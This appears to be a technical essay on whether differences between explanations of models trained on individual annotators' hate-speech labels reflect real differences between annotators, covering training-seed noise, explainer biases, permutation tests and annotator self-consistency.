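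Word lists are more convincing when someone also reads the tweets. In a dataset about sexism, Akhtar compared crowd workers' labels with a single set of expert labels, merged from the votes of feminist and anti-racism activists. Words such as "bitch" were associated with the label "sexist" in both. Akhtar found the differences by reading the tweets on which the two groups disagreed. The crowd workers had flagged some tweets that repeated another person's insults to criticise them, and the experts had not. The experts had flagged others that contained no obvious insult, perhaps because they knew the television programme behind the hashtag. These differences concern context and background knowledge, and a reader cannot tell from a list of single words whether a tweet quotes an insult or makes one.

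*Voices in a Crowd* also groups annotators by their labelling behaviour, without using their backgrounds. It clusters vectors derived from trained models, then describes the "voice" of each cluster through qualitative analysis. This avoids assuming that people with the same background share an outlook, but a researcher still has to decide what each cluster has in common, and could mistake lenient annotators for a group with its own convictions.

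### One model of the difference

Researchers can avoid comparing two models by training one model to predict the difference between groups, as Maeda and Lu did for 42,180 exam questions. To measure how much a question favoured girls or boys, they used an average of more than 1,300 students of each sex per question, whereas each Brexit tweet had three annotators per group.

The measure already adjusts for general ability, and a study of annotators could adjust for severity in a similar way. Immigrants would be expected to flag more of the Brexit tweets than students, so the model would need to predict which tweets have a larger or smaller gap than the groups' overall rates imply. A word associated with this adjusted gap would be better evidence of a difference in content than a word from two separate lists.

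Predicting the difference directly also shows whether there is anything to explain. On new questions, the predictions accounted for 32 percent of the variation in the measure for girls and boys, but only 4 percent for Native American and White students, where there were far fewer questions and students. The words behind the second set of predictions therefore deserve little trust. Maeda and Lu also checked their SHAP attributions by replacing the most influential word in each question with a marker for an unknown word. For words that favoured girls, the size of the attribution correlated at 0.95 with the change in the prediction. For words that favoured boys, the strength of the correlation was 0.71. The attributions therefore reflected fairly well what the model used.

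Even so, most of the words did not indicate unfair questions. "Narrator" and "feelings" predicted an advantage for girls, while "decay", "rounded" and "nearest" predicted one for boys. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same overall score, which would explain why words typical of writing tasks predict an advantage for girls. Since writing was part of what the exam was meant to test, that advantage may not be unfair.

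Maeda and Lu trained their model comparing girls and boys again with a second random seed. The two models predicted the measure about equally well, but their word scores correlated at only 0.60, even though the models had tens of thousands of questions to learn from. In a version that predicted the size of the difference instead of a category, the correlation was 0.66. Averaging the two models' scores raised the estimated reliability to 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. For the comparison of Native American and White students, it was still only 0.21 after averaging.

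## How much explanations change when the annotator does not

Maeda and Lu's word scores changed considerably between two training runs on the same exam questions. Explanations of per-annotator models can change in the same way, so a difference between the explanations of annotators A and B means little until researchers know how much two explanations of A differ. The noise floor is how much explanations of the same annotator differ when only chance elements, such as the random seed, change. The choice of explainer and its settings aren't random, but they can also change the explanation of the same annotator.

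### Two runs on the same labels

Zafar and colleagues published an early measurement for text classifiers. They fine-tuned four encoders on four sets of texts: financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and short biographies. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two models that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the encoder. The two models gave the same label to between 88 and 98 percent of test texts. When the labels matched, the researchers used the Jaccard index to compare the top quarter of words in the two explanations. They also compared each trained model with an "untrained" one, which kept the trained model's encoder but had new random weights in the layers above it.

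| Explainer | Overlap between two seeds | Overlap between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the text) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random lists would overlap much less, by about 14 percent. In a text of n words, each list holds n/4 words, so two random lists share n/16 words on average and contain 7n/16 distinct words between them, which gives an overlap of 1/7. The explanations from two seeds are therefore much more alike than random lists, but far from identical. In a 20-word text, where each list has five words, an overlap of 67 percent means that the lists share four words, and 43 percent means that they share three.

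The overlap also varied widely around the averages. For integrated gradients, it was 35 percent for RoBERTa on financial headlines and 82 percent for a smaller version of BERT on film reviews. One film-review sentence praised "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both BERT models correctly labelled it positive. The first model's top words included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the second's included "heart", "suspense" and the pieces of "deftly". The lists shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 20 percent. If these had been models of two annotators, a researcher could easily have concluded that the annotators cared about different qualities in a film.

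More surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that with three of the four explainers, a trained model's explanations overlapped about as much with an untrained model's as with a second trained model's. The shared encoder probably accounts for much of this, since it does most of the processing and the gradients have to pass through it. Two annotators' heads on one encoder could therefore produce similar word lists even if neither head had learned anything, so a high overlap is weak evidence that two annotators agree.

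### Explaining why nothing was found

Two seeds per combination give only a rough idea of how explanations vary. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models on each dataset with different seeds and kept those that were equally accurate. They explained only texts that all of these models labelled the same way. Their explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a model's output back through the network to the input words. It has no random component, so all the variation came from training. They measured the stability of the explanations for a text as

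S = (1/m) Σᵢ corr(eᵢ, ē₋ᵢ)

where eᵢ is the list of word scores from model i, ē₋ᵢ is the average list from the other models, and m is the number of models. Identical explanations give 1, and random ones give about 0.

In the first dataset, every sentence had ten words. Sentences in one class always contained the name "John", and those in the other contained "James". Explanations were almost perfectly stable, with nearly all the weight on the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Models can still learn this task perfectly, but stability for the second class fell to about 0.7. This kind of explainer can score only words that are present, and no word in these sentences was the reason for the label. The scores were small and spread across the sentence, with slightly more weight at the beginning and end and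 around the replaced word.

An S of 0.7 overstates how closely the explanations from two single models agree. S compares one model with the average of many, and averaging removes most of the noise from that second term. If each explanation is a common pattern plus independent noise, the correlation between two single models is about S², or 0.49. This lower figure is the relevant one when comparing one model trained for A with one trained for B.

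"Not hateful" looks like a class of the same kind. Hateful texts often contain slurs, threats or names of groups, and what harmless texts share is mainly the absence of these. This is an inference, because Loncour and colleagues did not test hate speech. Some support comes from *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025), which trained classifiers to detect statements of cause and effect. In texts without such statements, the top-scoring words included more punctuation and function words such as "the". The texts that matter most for comparing annotators are those that A's model labels hateful and B's model labels harmless. If the inference is right, B's explanation of such a text is likely to be the less stable one, and a word that appears only in B's list may be there by chance.

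The task had an even larger effect than the class. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for models that separated news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, although the texts also differed in length and language. If vocabulary is the reason, explanations should also be more stable for posts with open slurs than for posts with sarcasm or veiled hostility, which people tend to disagree about.

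### Words that can replace each other

This instability arises partly because different words often carry the same information. Suppose "go" and "home" nearly always appear together in the texts that annotator A labelled. One training run may give "go" a weight of 1.2 and "home" a weight of 0.2, and another run may do the reverse. In either model, the two words together add 1.4 to a text's score, so A's labels provide no reason to prefer one model.

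Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features, which for a text classifier would be words. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places the feature with the larger attribution in that model first.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

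They assume that training can produce one model in which "go" has the larger attribution and another in which "home" does. A complete ranking must put one of the two words first, say "go". If the ranking is also stable, it must put "go" first for both models. But to be faithful, it must put "home" first for the second model. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues call it deliberately simple. It rests almost entirely on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of two features' importance, so the practical question is how often this happens. They trained 50 models made of decision trees on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48 percent of comparisons between models, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of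 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2 percent. In a set of consumer loans, no correlated pair was unstable. For their order to be unstable, features must therefore be about equally important as well as correlated.

Rare labels made the problem worse. In artificial data with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, 7 of 20 correlated pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. With one positive example for every five negative ones, all 20 did. Many annotators label far fewer than one in six posts as hateful. If the result carries over to text, an annotator with a high severity threshold will have noisier explanations than one with a low threshold, even if both react to the same words.

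There is less evidence for text itself. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on word counts from online discussion groups, and the top word was unstable in 60 percent of documents. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with five seeds on film-review sentences and ranked the words by the attention they received. Among neighbouring words, 14.5 percent of pairs were unstable. For example, the order of "not" and "bad" differed in 40 percent of comparisons between models, which means that one of the five models disagreed with the other four. Across whole sentences, the rankings still correlated at 0.96. Caraker and colleagues describe the DistilBERT result as preliminary evidence, not an extension of their theorem, because attention weights lack some properties that their more detailed results require.

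### Identical labels, different gradients

Two models of A can give every input the same label and still have different explanations, so even perfect accuracy does not guarantee a single explanation. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. For any model with two labels, they show how to build another that gives every input the same label but has completely different gradients outside a narrow strip around the boundary between the labels.

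A single input x is enough to show how the construction works. Suppose the original model's score is x, so it labels every positive number "hateful" and every negative number "not hateful". Its gradient is 1 everywhere. We can build a second model from an unrelated function, sin x, by adding 2 where x is positive, subtracting 2 where x is negative, and joining the two pieces with a steep line near zero. The new score is still positive for positive x and negative for negative x, so all the labels stay the same. But away from zero the gradient is now cos x, because adding a constant doesn't change a gradient. At x = 3, a small increase in x raises the first model's score and lowers the second's.

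The theorem concerns only labels, and two models whose scores also matched at every point would have the same gradients. It also proves only that models with matching labels and different gradients exist, not that ordinary training produces them. To find out what training produces, Black and colleagues trained 500 small neural networks on each of several datasets and correlated the models' gradients for the same record. The table gives the average Spearman correlations, and its last column is a baseline that compares different records within one model.

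| Dataset | Different seed | One training record removed | Different records, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Income | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Seizures | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Drug dose | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

For seizures, two models' explanations of one patient were hardly more alike than one model's explanations of two different patients. German credit, the smallest dataset with 800 records, had the lowest correlation between seeds. Removing a single record lowered the correlation to 0.59. These datasets are not text, and the networks had no pretrained encoder, which might have made them more stable. But many annotators have supplied fewer than 800 labels, so the explanation of A's model may depend noticeably on which texts A happened to receive.

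Averaging the explanations of several models reduces the effect of the seed. Black and colleagues found that correlations rose steadily as they averaged over more models, up to 20. Features with similar importance need more models. In the data of Caraker and colleagues, two tumour measurements still changed order about 30 percent of the time in averages over 25 models. Averaging over seeds does not reduce the effect of the choice of texts, because every model of A learns from the same labels.

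### Random sampling inside the explainer

Gradients and integrated gradients give the same result every time for the same model, text and settings. LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP can give different results from run to run because they use a random sample of altered texts.

This noise is easy to calculate for the earlier model that adds 1 to the score only if "go" and "home" both appear, which gives each word a Shapley value of 0.5. A simple version of SHAP adds the words in random orders and credits the point to whichever of the two is added last. After N orders, the estimate for "go" has a standard error of 0.5/√N, or 0.05 for 100 orders. One run might therefore give "go" 0.55 and "home" 0.45, and the next might give the reverse. Using four times as many orders halves the standard error.

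Caraker and colleagues measured this kind of noise on the tumour data. They explained one fixed neural network 20 times with Kernel SHAP, each time using a different random set of background records to fill in for absent features. With 50 background records, 11 percent of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, and with 200, 4 percent did. When they retrained the network instead, 87 percent did, although some of that may come from using a different split of the data for each run. Training appears to matter far more than sampling here. The rankings were based on averages over many records, so the explanation of a single text would be noisier.

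Researchers can remove much of the sampling noise from a comparison by using the same altered texts for both annotators. If A's and B's models were identical, the difference between their explanations would then be exactly zero. With separate random orders in the example above, the difference would have a standard error of 0.07. Noise from the training seed can't be removed this way, because training on A's labels and training on B's can follow different paths even with the same seed.

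### What explainers favour

Kamp and colleagues looked for preferences that come from the explainers themselves. They generated artificial texts of 20 symbols, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random, so there was nothing to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, with ten seeds each and recorded which position each of six explainers scored highest. An explainer with no preference should score each of the 20 positions highest equally often. They measured the departure from this uniform distribution with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

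On the full stops and commas, the distance for BERT was 0.53 with plain gradients, 0.23 with LIME and 0.11 with integrated gradients. The corresponding distances for ModernBERT were 0.66, 0.07 and 0.16. With plain gradients, the top symbol in ModernBERT was very often the first one in the text. Because all six explainers were applied to the same models, the gaps between explainers must come from the explainers themselves, even if the models have position preferences of their own. In five of the six combinations of dataset and encoder, plain gradients differed most from the other methods in the positions they favoured.

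If researchers use the same explainer for both annotators, its biases should partly cancel out. They may even make the annotators look more alike than they are, because the same punctuation marks or words from the same positions keep appearing in both lists of top words. The biases don't cancel out when one model has learned much more than the other. Suppose A supplied thousands of labels and B only a few. A's top words may be slurs, while B's are mostly commas and opening words, because B's model has no strong signal to outweigh the explainer's biases. The difference between the lists would then reflect how many texts each annotator labelled.

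How much explanations vary between seeds also depends on the explainer. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) compared explanations of ten BERT models and found that their own method, ALTI, was more consistent than gradient-based ones. ALTI tracks how information from each word mixes with that of other words in the encoder, but it ignores the output layer. Like attention weights, it is therefore useless for comparing annotators' heads in a multi-task model, however consistent its explanations are.

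Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. For example, a word's attributions can be combined into a score by taking their length or their signed sum. When Zafar and colleagues removed words from film-review sentences in the order given by integrated gradients, BERT changed its label after losing 38 percent of the words with lengths and 71 percent with signed sums, compared with 61 percent when words were removed in random order. SmoothGrad also depends on how much noise is added to the copies of the text. At the default level, its results were almost identical to those of plain gradients, so Zafar and colleagues tried four levels and kept the one that did best on the removal test. Two teams using the same explainer on the same model could therefore report different words as important.

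### Disagreement between explainers and disagreement between people

Explainers often disagree in other fields too. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) found systematic disagreement among five explainers applied to the same models of the same students. Such disagreement has nothing to do with annotators, though readers may be tempted to link it to them when the task is subjective.

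Muscato and colleagues link inconsistent explanations to the subjectivity of the task, though they add that the link needs further study. Their examples do not support it. All the annotators labelled the abusive message to a chatbot as abusive, so there was no disagreement for the explanations to reflect. The three explainers also ran on the same trained model, so any effect the annotators' views had on its weights was the same for all three. The inconsistency must therefore come from the explainers, their settings or the output they explained.

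The second example, a post about clothes from a dataset on irony, has the same problem. Integrated gradients gave the most weight to "suburbs", while LIME gave the most to "fleece" and "shorts". The annotators had disagreed slightly about the post, but the model was trained on majority labels, not on each annotator's labels. The researchers also chose both examples from the texts on which the models were least confident, where explanations may well be less stable than usual.

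A weaker version of the claim could still be true. On subjective tasks, the evidence for a label may be spread over many words, and explainers may disagree more when no single word determines the label. Muscato and colleagues could test this by comparing how much the explainers disagree on unanimous and disputed texts of similar length, on which the model is equally confident. Even a clear result would show only that disputed texts are harder to explain, not which annotator reacts to which word.

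### When both explanations are right

Differences between seeds need not be errors. Zafar and colleagues point out that texts are often redundant. A review may praise a film in several places, and a model needs only some of them to recognise it as positive. Black and colleagues suggest that equally good models may have "distinct *rationales*" for the same predictions. If one model of A relies on "go" and another on "home", an explainer should report different words for the two. Someone checking a particular model before a company uses it needs to know which word that model relies on, whatever a second training run would have produced.

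For conclusions about A, though, it doesn't matter whether the variation is real or an error of the explainer. Both models learned from the same labels by A, so the switch from "go" to "home" can't reflect anything about A. If a new seed can produce this switch between two models of A, the same switch between A's model and B's may also have nothing to do with the annotators.

A word that ranks highly under every seed is better evidence, but it can still mislead. If every text A labelled contained either both "go" and "home" or neither, A's labels could not show which of the two words A minds. The pretrained encoder might still make "home" easier to use, perhaps because it represents the word more distinctly, and every model would then rely on it. The explanation would be stable across seeds and faithful to each model, but it would not show how A reacts to "home". That would require A's labels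 for texts that contain only one of the words, such as "go away" and "happy to be home".

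## Testing whether a difference belongs to the annotator

A difference between the explanations for annotators A and B is evidence about them only if it exceeds the noise floor. Researchers can check this with a permutation test, a standard method for judging whether two sets of measurements differ by more than chance. The steps below apply it to annotators' explanations.

### Runs within and between annotators

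1. Train several models on A's labels and equally many on B's, with the same design and settings but a new seed each time.
2. Explain all the models with the same explainer, on the same new texts.
3. Compute the distance between the explanations of every pair of models, for example 1 minus their rank correlation, averaged over the texts.
4. Subtract the average distance between models of the same annotator, which is the noise floor, from the average distance between models of different annotators. Call the result T.
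5. Divide the models into two equal sets in every other possible way, ignoring whose labels they learned from, and compute T for each split.
6. Find the share of all splits, including the real one, with a T at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Suppose there are three models per annotator, every two models of the same annotator are 0.35 apart, and every two models of different annotators are 0.55 apart. The real T is 0.20. Each of the other splits exchanges one of A's models for one of B's. The average distance is then 0.48 within the sets and 0.46 between them, so T is −0.02. The real split stands out clearly, but there are only 10 splits, so the p-value is 0.10. With n models per annotator, the number of distinct splits is

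(2n)! / (2 × n! × n!)

The 2 in the denominator is there because exchanging the names of the two sets doesn't change T.

| Models per annotator | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 6,435 | 0.0002 |

With three runs per annotator, no difference, however large, can be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing many pairs of annotators takes more runs. The 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus form 153 pairs, and a simple correction divides the threshold by 153, to about 0.0003. Meeting that threshold requires eight runs per annotator, or 144 models. Reporting T next to the noise floor also makes sense, because with many runs even a trivial difference can have a low p-value.

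Training only one model per annotator would take less computation, but it can't show whether a difference belongs to the annotator, even if the explained texts, of which there may be thousands, are treated as the measurements. Kamp and colleagues used their randomly labelled texts, where there was no rule to find, to compare the positions that explanations favoured under different seeds with simulated explanations that picked positions at random. For every combination of encoder, explainer and dataset, the seeds differed from each other by more than random picking would produce (p < 0.05). With enough texts, then, a test can find a significant difference between two models that differ only in their seeds. It would probably find one between A's model and B's too, whatever the annotators thought.

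Once the overall test has found a difference, researchers will want to know which words account for it. To leave out unstable results, they could adapt a method from Black and colleagues, who let several models vote on a label and withhold it unless a binomial test shows a clear winner. The same rule could apply to the order of two words. If "home" outranks "go" in nine of A's ten models, the p-value is 0.02 and the order is worth reporting, but if it does so in only eight, the p-value is 0.11 and the order should be withheld.

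### Models that share an encoder

In a multi-task model, each training run produces one explanation for A and one for B, both affected by the same random variation in the shared encoder. The two explanations might therefore be only 0.20 apart, while A's explanations from two different runs are 0.35 apart. A researcher who compared these numbers would conclude that A's explanations resemble B's more than they resemble each other. Retraining only the heads on a finished encoder doesn't fix this, because it leaves out the encoder's variation and so underestimates how much each annotator's explanations vary between runs.

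Researchers should therefore rerun the whole model and compare only explanations from different runs, such as A in run 1 with A in run 2, and A in run 1 with B in run 2. The permutation test also changes, because the two heads from one run belong together and the only valid rearrangement is to swap the names A and B within a run. With n runs, this gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.06 with five runs (16 arrangements) and 0.03 with six (32 arrangements).

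### Slips that every seed repeats

A low p-value in these tests shows that two annotators' labels lead to different explanations, but the annotators may still share the same standard. Suppose A and B label the same ten texts containing "home", five of which are hateful by the standard they share. A carelessly marks two harmless texts as hateful, for a total of seven, and B overlooks two hateful ones, for a total of three. Every model of A learns from the seven and every model of B from the three, so "home" is likely to get a higher score in all of A's models. Five runs each can then give a p-value of 0.008. Fifty runs each would make the wrong conclusion, that A and B have different standards, look more certain, because a new seed doesn't change the labels.

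Slips on this scale are realistic, given that people repeated only 74.4 percent of their own labels for contested tweets in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues. Suppose that each person has a fixed opinion of each tweet but gives the opposite label with probability e. Two rounds then match with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

which equals 0.744 when e is about 0.15. A person would make one or two slips in ten texts, though probably fewer on easier ones.

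### Separate halves and resampled texts

To tell slips from differences in standards, researchers first need texts that both annotators have labelled, so that a difference in their labels can't come from having labelled different texts. Many datasets have too few of these. The tweets in *Agreeing to Disagree* have five labels each from a pool of 334 people, so the average pair of annotators shares only about two tweets. The Brexit tweets are much better suited because all six annotators labelled them.

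One control is to divide the shared texts at random into two halves and train models on each half separately. This gives four sets of models, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂. If d is the average distance between two sets, the comparison is

T = ½ [d(A₁, B₂) + d(A₂, B₁)] − ½ [d(A₁, A₂) + d(B₁, B₂)]

Every distance in this formula compares two models that learned from different texts, with different labelling slips. If A and B share a standard and are equally careless, T should be close to zero on average. The formula leaves out d(A₁, B₁) because those models learned from the same texts, which makes them more alike. However, each model learns from only half of its annotator's labels, so noise may hide a real difference. Averaging over many random divisions makes T more stable, but the divisions reuse the same labels, so they aren't independent measurements.

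A standard way to get a p-value is to swap labels at random. For each text that A and B both labelled, a program swaps their labels with probability one half. This creates two fictitious annotators, each a mixture of A and B. If A and B apply the same standard and make mistakes equally often, the explanations for the fictitious pair should differ about as much as those for the real pair. Repeating this 19 times, with new models trained each time, allows a p-value as low as 1/20, or 0.05, and 99 repetitions allow 0.01. A difference in severity threshold can also produce a low p-value, because swapping evens out how often each annotator uses the label "hateful".

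Resampling shows how much a result depends on the particular texts. A program draws 500 texts at random from the 500 shared texts, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some texts appear several times and about 37 percent don't appear at all. The researcher trains new models of A and B on this draw, records the difference in their scores for "home", and repeats the whole process at least a hundred times. If the middle 95 percent of the differences include zero, the data do not show that "home" matters more to A than to B. In the example with ten texts, the difference depends on four slips, so it would vary greatly from draw to draw.

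### Asking the same person twice

Splitting A's labels into halves or resampling them can account for slips on single texts, but not for a mood that lasts a whole session. If A labelled everything on one irritable afternoon, the irritability affects both halves. The researcher can detect this only if A labels the same texts again on another day. The researcher can then train models on each round and use the distance between A's two rounds as the noise floor.

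Few researchers collect such data. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistently people agreed with themselves, including one on abusive language. Most of the repeat labelling took place in the same session, when people may remember their first answer. Two of the papers compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that very few of the people interviewed about annotation had measured self-consistency, though one called it "low-hanging fruit" for checking an annotator's quality.

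The available results suggest that inconsistency is normal. Across Abercrombie and colleagues' four tasks, individual consistency ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, so a few careless people can't account for the average of 74.2 percent. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), an earlier study of hate speech labels, found 74.5 percent over a similar interval.

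In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators identified techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled some of the texts again. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.44 between one person's two rounds and about 0.32 between different people. Experts were more consistent between rounds than others, at 0.51 compared with 0.39. Some of the change between rounds may be learning, since the experts agreed slightly more with each other in the second round. If so, the difference between rounds overstates the noise in an annotator's labels.

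A person's severity threshold can also move between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. On 80 hidden repeats, the first annotator gave the same label 61 times and the second 67 times. The second annotator called 5.6 percent of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in another batch, labelled on a different day. There was no trend within either batch. The items came in random order, so the shift affected all kinds of items about equally. Annotators of hate speech should get their texts in random order too. If an annotator sees all the texts about immigration on a day when they are more severe, the model may overestimate how much words about immigration matter to that person.

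### How many people a claim about a group needs

A claim about immigrants or women in general covers people who did not label any of the data, so its strength depends on the number of annotators in each group. The researcher should average each annotator's explanations over all seeds and then run the permutation test by reassigning annotators between the groups. With three people in each group, there are again only 10 splits, so the p-value is at least 0.10. The comparison of three immigrants with three students therefore could not have passed this test, even with perfect models and hundreds of seeds. If the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, for example that "Islam" would matter more to the immigrants, they could have counted 20 arrangements and reached a p-value of 0.05 at best.

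Permuting models instead of annotators hides this limit. Training five seeds for each of the six annotators gives 30 models and about 78 million splits, so the p-value can be tiny even though five models of one immigrant contain no information about other immigrants.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested labels with the person as the unit, shuffling demographic profiles among annotators while keeping each annotator's labels together. Their index divides the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means that the group's members are no closer to each other than to outsiders. They applied it to 104 Americans who each judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. The nine white men had an index of 0.218 / 0.173 = 1.26, which remained significant after correction for multiple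 tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this to the men's strong tendency to call conversations safe, which might be only a high severity threshold. The same shuffle would work for explanations, with the average similarity between two people's explanations in place of agreement.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) compared real groups of annotators with random groups of the same sizes to see how much of the polarisation in a comment's labels each group explains. Labels are polarised when they cluster around separate values. Estimates of a single comment's polarisation became little more precise beyond 20 annotators in two sets of chatbot conversations, the only datasets they knew of with so many annotators per comment. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, some comments remained polarised within every possible group of three or more, so no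 group could fully explain the split.

Their significance test is weaker than a permutation test, which they tried but found too slow. They use a t-test to compare a group's score with the average score of the random groups, but they should compare it with the spread of those scores. For example, if the random groups' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, many random groups will score higher than a real group that scores 0.02. But with 100 random groups, the standard error of their average is only 0.005, so 0.02 is four standard errors away and looks highly significant. This may be why one of their significant scores is only −0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their finding that race and gender consistently explain polarisation needs confirmation with a permutation test.

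There is no general rule for how many labels a group needs. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls this an empirical question that usually depends on the budget. Simulations can at least provide estimates.

### Simulated annotators with known rules

Nobody can look up the true reason for a real annotator's label, so a researcher can't check whether a reported difference is correct. A researcher can check this with simulated annotators, having written the rules that produce their labels.

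Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators in two groups that held opposite opinions on a chosen share of 500 items. Each annotator also had their own rate of random labelling. Their statistical method, NUTMEG, estimates each group's opinion of each item while discounting annotators who seem to label at random. It recovered most of both groups' opinions. However, when the groups rarely differed, it overestimated their disagreement, an error that would be hard to notice in real data.

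In the simulation, smaller minorities also needed more labels per item. With 45 of the 150 annotators in the minority, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's opinions with 92 percent accuracy. With 15, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item, because many items would otherwise have at most one label from the minority.

Other simulations have made the annotators' errors more realistic. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which studies whether a language model can replace human annotators, gives each simulated person a tendency towards certain labels when making an error, with twice the weight of the error pattern that everyone shares. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates two AI annotators with almost the same accuracy, 93.6 and 93.8 percent, but opposite biases. One misses 3 percent of positive cases in one group and 30 percent in another. If "positive" meant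 hateful and the groups were texts with and without "home", the models of these two annotators would differ over "home" even though both annotators were aiming at the same labels.

These three simulations test conclusions drawn from labels, not from explanations. The closest test of explanations is the experiment in which Loncour and colleagues made the name "John" decide the label and found that the explanations put nearly all the weight on it. Researchers could extend this to pairs of annotators. They would take the texts that A and B really labelled, replace the labels with those of simulated annotators, and run the whole procedure, from training to the permutation test, on pairs such as these:

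| Simulated pair | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Same rule, slips on different texts | No difference |
| Same rule, 2,000 labels from one annotator and 100 from the other | No difference |
| Same word weights, different severity thresholds | No difference in words |
| One annotator gives "home" a higher weight | A difference for "home" |

At a threshold of 0.05, about 5 in 100 pairs of the first kind should produce a false alarm. If 20 do, the procedure is treating random slips as differences in standards. Pairs of the last kind show how often the procedure finds a real difference with the number of labels available. If it finds only 30 in 100, then finding no difference between the real A and B is little evidence that they share a standard. Good results in a simulation are a minimum requirement, because a rule that adds up word weights suits an explainer that scores words, whereas real annotators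 also respond to sarcasm and context.

### Behavior Alignment Explainability

Behavior Alignment Explainability (BAE), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, is a score for whether annotators with similar labels also have similar explanations. It compares two tables. The entry for annotators i and j is Cohen's kappa between their labels in the first table, S_true, and the similarity of their explanations in the second, S_model:

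BAE = 1 − ‖S_model − S_true‖ / ‖S_true‖

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, as in DIC, and a perfect score is 1. For each annotator's "explanation", Zhang and colleagues use an average instead of word scores. They average either the features in the model's second-to-last layer or, for models with attention, the attention to each region of an image or frame of a video. They measure similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

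The table gives the scores for the street scenes and emotion videos also used to test DIC. Its third column is calculated from the formula and the published DIC values, and is not itself a published result.

| | Random features | Identical features, published | Identical features, from the formula | D-LEMA | QuMAB, features | QuMAB, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
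| Healthiness | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Safety | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Liveliness | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Orderliness | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Emotions in video | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

QuMAB clearly beats both baselines in the published figures, but the scores for the baseline with identical features don't match the formula. If all annotators have the same features, every cosine is 1. When a model predicts the majority label for everyone, DIC compares the same table of ones with the same kappas, so this baseline's BAE should equal 1 minus that DIC. The resulting values are about twice the published ones or more, and for happiness and orderliness they are higher than QuMAB's scores. Zhang and colleagues may have included a step that the formula omits, such as the two-dimensional projection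 they use for their plots. Until that is clear, the comparison with this baseline is hard to trust.

Low agreement between annotators, which is common for hate speech, can also give completely unrelated explanations a good score, simply because most of the kappas are close to zero. If three annotators have kappas of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, explanations with cosines of 0 would have a BAE of 0.54, as high as QuMAB's best score for features.

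Even a high score from a good model would not show that the explanations are correct. Suppose a researcher applies BAE to the word scores for "those people go home", which are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 for A and 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for B. The cosine is 0.91. If a faulty explainer swapped the scores of "those" and "people" for both annotators, both explanations would be wrong, but the cosine and BAE would not change, because the cosine depends only on how the two lists relate to each other.

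BAE can also penalise correct explanations. Two annotators who weigh every word identically but have different severity thresholds should have identical explanations. But their labels differ, so their kappa is below 1, and BAE counts the mismatch between explanation similarity and kappa as an error.

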